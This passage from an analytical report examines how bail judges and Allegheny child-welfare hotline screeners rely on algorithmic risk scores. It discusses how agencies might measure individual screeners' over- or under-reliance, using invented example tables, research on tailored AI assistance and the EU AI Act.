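The better and worse judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Worse judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. Their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points in the shifts after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. For this comparison, the researchers counted judges as "better" if they had more than a 10 percent chance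 of beating the algorithm, so the group probably includes some who didn't beat it.

The method can miss over-reliance. A judge who copies the algorithm's ranking exactly will match its misconduct rate, so her result will be zero. She will look better than 90 percent of her colleagues even if she never reads the case file and so misses a good reason to depart from the algorithm. The best judges' results suggest that such reasons exist. Measuring how much a judge loses by missing them would require comparing her with the best result attainable from the algorithm and the file together.

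### Were the judges trying to do something else?

The researchers count a judge as worse if more of the people she releases miss court or are rearrested. But a judge may reasonably care about other things. She might release a father who is somewhat likely to miss a hearing because his children would otherwise go into care, or jail someone who is unlikely to be rearrested but whose next crime would be serious. She would then look unskilled even though she was pursuing a different aim.

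Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. They also repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests as misconduct, and the results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the results either, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among equally risky defendants. Among defendants of similar race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

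These checks answer the objection about serious crimes well, but they answer the one about the father less well, because none of the groups separates defendants by family circumstances or employment. The researchers accept that if judges pursue aims the law doesn't allow, we can still conclude that they fall short of their legal mandate, but not that they are bad at predicting misconduct.

### Which of these conditions could a hotline meet?

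The table compares the bail court with Allegheny's hotline, for which the staffing figures come from Cheng and Chouldechova's data for 2016 to 2019.

| What the method needs | Bail court | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reach people by chance | Yes, within a shift | Possible if each call goes to the next free screener, but supervisors redirect some |
| One person makes the decision | The judge | The screener recommends and the supervisor decides |
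| Enough people with enough cases | 62 judges, about 610 cases each | 27 senior and junior screeners, about 790 referrals each |
| Outcomes for most cases | 83 percent released | About 41 percent screened in |
| One goal that everyone can measure | Set by law | No agreed measure |

A hotline could meet the first two conditions by rotating calls and saving screeners' own recommendations, but it would still have findings only for referrals that the supervisor screened in. The number of staff is somewhat low, since a line fitted to 27 points is less certain than one fitted to 62, but a large hotline could pool several years of data.

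The share of cases with outcomes is a harder problem. At the bail court, the line had to extend only from typical release rates of about 83 percent to 100 percent. For Allegheny's low-scoring referrals, it would have to extend from 31 percent, and small errors in its slope would make the estimate unreliable. The method is more promising for flagged referrals, because staff screened in 61 percent of them in the early years and perhaps around 80 percent later. An analyst might be able to estimate how many closed flagged referrals an investigator would have found worrying, but would have little hope of doing the same for low-scoring ones.

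Defining the goal is harder still, because the Allegheny tool predicts removal from home, which is only a stand-in for maltreatment. For example, a child may stay at home after abuse because a grandmother moves in. Imagine two screeners who each send 100 families for investigation. A court later removes 12 children from the first screener's families and eight from the second's, but another ten children in the second group have families who accept help and keep them safely at home. The second screener looks worse if judged by removals, and worse still beside an algorithm built to predict them, but the county might well prefer her decisions.

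Using investigators' findings instead would not settle the matter, because they partly reflect the investigator's own judgment. Angelova and colleagues say their method suits settings where the goal is known and well measured. They warn that it is hard to apply where people may legitimately pursue several goals at once, as judges do in sentencing.

Hospital records avoid part of the problem because they cover children whether or not the hotline screened them in. If calls reached screeners at random, a county could compare later injuries among all the children each screener had handled. This would test the results of each screener's decisions as a whole, but it would not show whether she relied on the score too much or too little. It would also require many children per screener. If 10 percent of children had a later injury, the margin of error on the difference between two screeners with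 600 children each would be about 3.4 percentage points, or a third of the injury rate.

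## What should an agency publish and do about differences between screeners?

An agency usually can't tell from its case records which screeners rely on the score too much, because it rarely learns what happened to the families it screened out. But it can report far more than a single concurrence rate and match training to the screeners who need it.

### A report on five screeners

The table covers a year at an invented hotline where referrals scoring 18 to 20 are flagged and those scoring 1 to 10 are closed by default. Ana, Beth, Carla and Donna each took about 1,000 scored referrals, including 100 flagged and 200 low-scoring. Eve, a temporary screener, took 150, including 15 flagged and 30 low-scoring. Brackets and ± signs show 95 percent ranges. To keep the example simple, the flag has no effect beyond the slope.

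| | Ana | Beth | Carla | Donna | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: screener recommended investigating | 95% (89–98) | 95% (89–98) | 48% (38–58) | 50% (40–60) | 60% (36–80) |
| Low score: screener recommended closing | 20% (15–26) | 70% (63–76) | 55% (48–62) | 85% (79–89) | 70% (52–83) |
| Threshold: chance of recommending an investigation at a score of 13 | 88% ± 2 | 65% ± 2 | 47% ± 3 | 34% ± 3 | 46% ± 8 |
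| Responsiveness: rise in that chance per score point, in percentage points | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 5.0 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.6 | 2.3 ± 1.5 |
| Flagged: supervisor screened in | 78% | 90% | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| Flagged and closed: new report within 60 days | 3 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 38 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 5 |

In their recommendations on flagged referrals, Ana and Beth are about 45 points above Carla and Donna, a gap far too large to be chance. The recommendations don't show whether the flag caused any of them. Eve's range is so wide that she could be close to Carla or well above her.

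Ana and Beth differ on low-scoring referrals, where Beth recommends closing 70 percent and Ana only 20 percent. Ana's agreement with the flags therefore probably comes from a general readiness to investigate. That doesn't prove she is too cautious, because the table doesn't show what the families needed.

Ana has the highest threshold, but if supervisors give her the most worrying calls, those calls explain part of her 88 percent.

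Carla and Donna look alike on flagged referrals, but Donna's recommendations rise with the score and Carla's hardly do. A manager could ask Carla whether she uses the score at all. Beth's steep slope is harder to interpret, since she may be following the score or closely reading the same records it is based on.

Supervisors narrow the gap between Ana and Carla on flagged referrals from 47 points to 16. Families experience the supervisors' decisions, not the screeners' recommendations, so this row is the best guide to whether the hotline treats families consistently. It doesn't show that the supervisors were right to change the recommendations.

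The last row justifies very little. Callers reported 24 percent of Carla's closed referrals again and 10 percent of Donna's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, and later calls don't reliably show whether closing a referral was a mistake. Supervisors, not screeners, also decided some of these closures. Ana recommended closing only five flagged referrals, but 22 were closed, so her supervisor closed at least 17 against her advice.

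An agency should not publish this table with a column for each screener, even without names, because everyone in the office would know which column was the temporary screener's. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors and pooled their personal details for the same reason. A public version could say that screeners recommended investigating 72 percent of flagged referrals, that supervisors screened in 75 percent, and that the four regular screeners' rates had a standard deviation of 23 points, when chance alone would produce 4 or 5. A hotline with several dozen staff could add the 25th and 75th percentiles of its screeners' rates. Either version should state the period covered, the rules in force and how many referrals had no score.

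### When a warning helps half the staff

A manager who sees Beth's slope might warn the whole team against following the score too readily. In another invented example, ten screeners take a practice test in which each disagrees with the tool on 40 referrals, and the tool is right on 20 of them. Five screeners accept most of the tool's advice, and the other five ignore most of it. The agency warns all ten that the tool makes mistakes, then gives them a second test of the same kind.

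| Errors per screener | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers before the warning | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Followers after the warning | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Skeptics before the warning | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Skeptics after the warning | 1 | 18 | 19 |

The warning reduced each follower's errors by five and increased each skeptic's by five, so the average stayed at 16. Readers of a trial that reported only the average would conclude that the warning had no effect. If the agency had warned only the followers, the average would have fallen to 13.5.

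Real participants have shown a somewhat similar pattern. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people answered six logic questions with AI advice and guessed how many they had got right. Some then completed a tutorial with feedback and answered six more. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average change in accuracy after the tutorial was not significant. But accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent among people who had underrated themselves. It rose from 46 to 51 percent among those who had overrated themselves, though that rise could be chance.

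Part of this would probably have happened without a tutorial, because people who scored better than they guessed had often been lucky and, as with the radiologists, were unlikely to be as lucky again. The before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from harm done by the tutorial.

### Do different people need different remedies?

One common remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques meant to interrupt hasty agreement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several of these techniques and found that they reduced over-reliance overall. It also split the participants by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In one part of the task, identifying the source of carbohydrates in a meal, the reduction was significant among people who enjoy such thinking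 but not among the rest. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when its true size is the same in both, so this only hints that the benefit differs. If it does, a hotline that required everyone to answer first could widen the differences among its staff.

Sorting people by what they do may work better. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. An exploratory analysis suggested that these people became more accurate when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

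Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested tailoring AI assistance to each person. Participants played doctors to fictional aliens and solved logic puzzles under time pressure. The researchers deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong on a few of the early puzzles. In a first experiment with 147 people, responses to two of these puzzles were enough to sort participants into a more and a less over-reliant half with 92 percent accuracy.

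A second experiment, with 526 people, used two of these puzzles to decide what kind of help each person would get. Over-reliers in the group with fitted help saw no recommendation when the AI was uncertain. The others in that group saw one on every puzzle, but had to answer before seeing it on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. The table compares fitted help with standard help, which always shows the recommendation before people answer. It gives people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

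| | Fitted help | Standard help |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +4 | +4 |
| Over-reliers | +3 | −3 |
| Others | +5 | +9 |

Tailoring the help made no difference on average. It raised over-reliers' accuracy by six points, which is statistically significant. The others' accuracy fell by four points, which could be chance. This is the best evidence that a remedy can help one kind of person without changing the average.

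A hotline would struggle to copy the fitted help, because it depended on knowing when the AI was wrong. The researchers treated every wrong recommendation as an uncertain one, so their software hid the advice that would have misled over-reliers. The Allegheny score comes with no signal of when it is wrong. The fitted help may also have taught some people bad habits. Among people who were not over-reliers, those with fitted help followed 41 percent of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session, compared with 18 percent for those who got a random mixture of help.

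Adapting help to the case may matter more than adapting it to the person. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, in which people chose exercises for fictional people. Participants were more accurate with software that varied its help than with software that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. This was true both of people who enjoyed effortful thinking (those with a high need for cognition) and of people who didn't, and the mix of help that worked best for accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from software designed to teach them than from software designed to make them accurate, but the larger second experiment did not reproduce that result.

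Explanations can also change how much groups differ in their reliance on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, laypeople over-relied on the AI more than tutors did when they saw only its answer, or the answer with highlighted text. When the explanation consisted only of written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. The reasoning could have made laypeople more careful or tutors less careful, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

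In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted explanations to a person's current level of trust. Participants rated their trust in a simulated AI after every case. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Giving reasons for the advice only when trust was low reduced under-reliance, and giving reasons against it only when trust was high reduced over-reliance. Giving supporting reasons every time made the doctors less accurate. In a separate test with science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

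These results come from groups of only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and participants learned the right answer after every case. The results suggest that one person can need opposite remedies on different days. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) built software that learns which kind of help suits each decision-maker, and used simulations to identify who would benefit. Srinivasan and Thomason object that such software assumes a person always responds the same way to a given kind of help, when experience with the help can change her trust.

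None of these experiments used hotline staff. For now, a sensible hotline would base each screener's training on how they handle practice referrals, and test them again afterwards. Personality questionnaires are a weaker basis for that choice. Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliers had a lower need for cognition in their first experiment, but the link was not statistically significant in their second.

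### Should an agency measure individuals at all?

Small caseloads are a good reason to hesitate before acting on a screener's rate. If 49 temporary screeners all had a true concurrence rate of 61 percent and handled 15 flagged referrals each, about nine would fall below 50 percent by chance, and a manager who called them in would be reacting to bad luck. Shrinkage reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

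Staff also have an interest in privacy. A screener's personal rate is a kind of personnel record, and it could do her great harm if it reached the press after a child's death. Readers would see that she had closed 50 flagged referrals, but not what she had learned from doctors and teachers.

Even inside the agency, judging screeners by a personal rate can penalize good decisions. A screener who takes many calls from pediatricians will often have better information than the score reflects, and so more reason to override it. If her manager wants 80 percent concurrence and she is at 61, the easiest way to comply is to accept 19 more flags in every hundred, including any she has good grounds to reject. Staff at Allegheny reported pressure from override reviews even without a stated target. A target for responsiveness would be no safer, because a screener could raise her slope by copying the score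 whenever she was unsure.

Families, however, have an interest in the agency comparing individual screeners. In the invented hotline, a flagged referral has a 90 percent chance of an investigation if Beth takes the call and a 62 percent chance if Carla does. Parents can't choose who answers the phone, and no single family can discover that another screener would have made a different decision, so the difference will stay hidden unless the agency looks for it.

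The objections are strongest against publishing names, setting targets and using the rates for discipline, and an agency could rule out these uses in writing before it collects any data. The objections to calculating the rates, giving each screener her own figures in private and publishing the spread are much weaker. The agency could also review a random sample of decisions that agreed with the flag, as well as the overrides, so that agreeing is not always the safer choice for the screener.

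Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how much each person relies on a system. It also doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, gives the new start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act as 2 December 2027 in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A Pennsylvania county's hotline would not normally fall under the Act anyway. In an article from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca points out that oversight rules like these assume that adding a human will reduce errors. To test that assumption,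 an agency would have to do more than the Act requires.

### Feedback and practice referrals

Many screeners would probably welcome more information about their own work. The Allegheny staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed strongly favored design ideas that offered them understanding, control and feedback. They were less comfortable with some of the tool's statistical reasoning, including comparing a family with similar past cases. This suggests giving each screener her own figures and the later history of families she dealt with, but not a list of similar past cases.

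Feedback works best when it is fast and complete. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people adjusted their reliance within a few rounds when they learned the right answer each time, but the researchers point out that such answers often come late in real life. Hotline screeners learn some answers late and others never. A screener would hear about her needless investigations but seldom about her wrongful closures, so if she learned only from what she heard, she would gradually close more referrals, whether or not that improved her decisions.

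Practice referrals, with answers from a panel, can identify both screeners who follow the score too readily and screeners who ignore it when it is right. The puzzles in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments contained deliberately wrong advice, which can identify only the first group. A hotline would need mistaken flags, such as one on a family with a reassuring doctor's report, and correct flags, such as one on a truancy call that looks harmless. It would also need both correct and mistaken low scores. It should never put a false score on a live referral, since a child could be hurt.

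Ten practice referrals each quarter, half of them with a misleading score, would give each screener 20 misleading scores a year. If she followed half of them, the margin of error on her rate would be about 22 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish someone who nearly always follows a wrong score from someone who rarely does, but not to rank the people in between. Screeners may also be more careful when they know a case is a test. Screeners should be free to dispute the panel's answers, because if several experienced people reject the same answer, the panel may be wrong.
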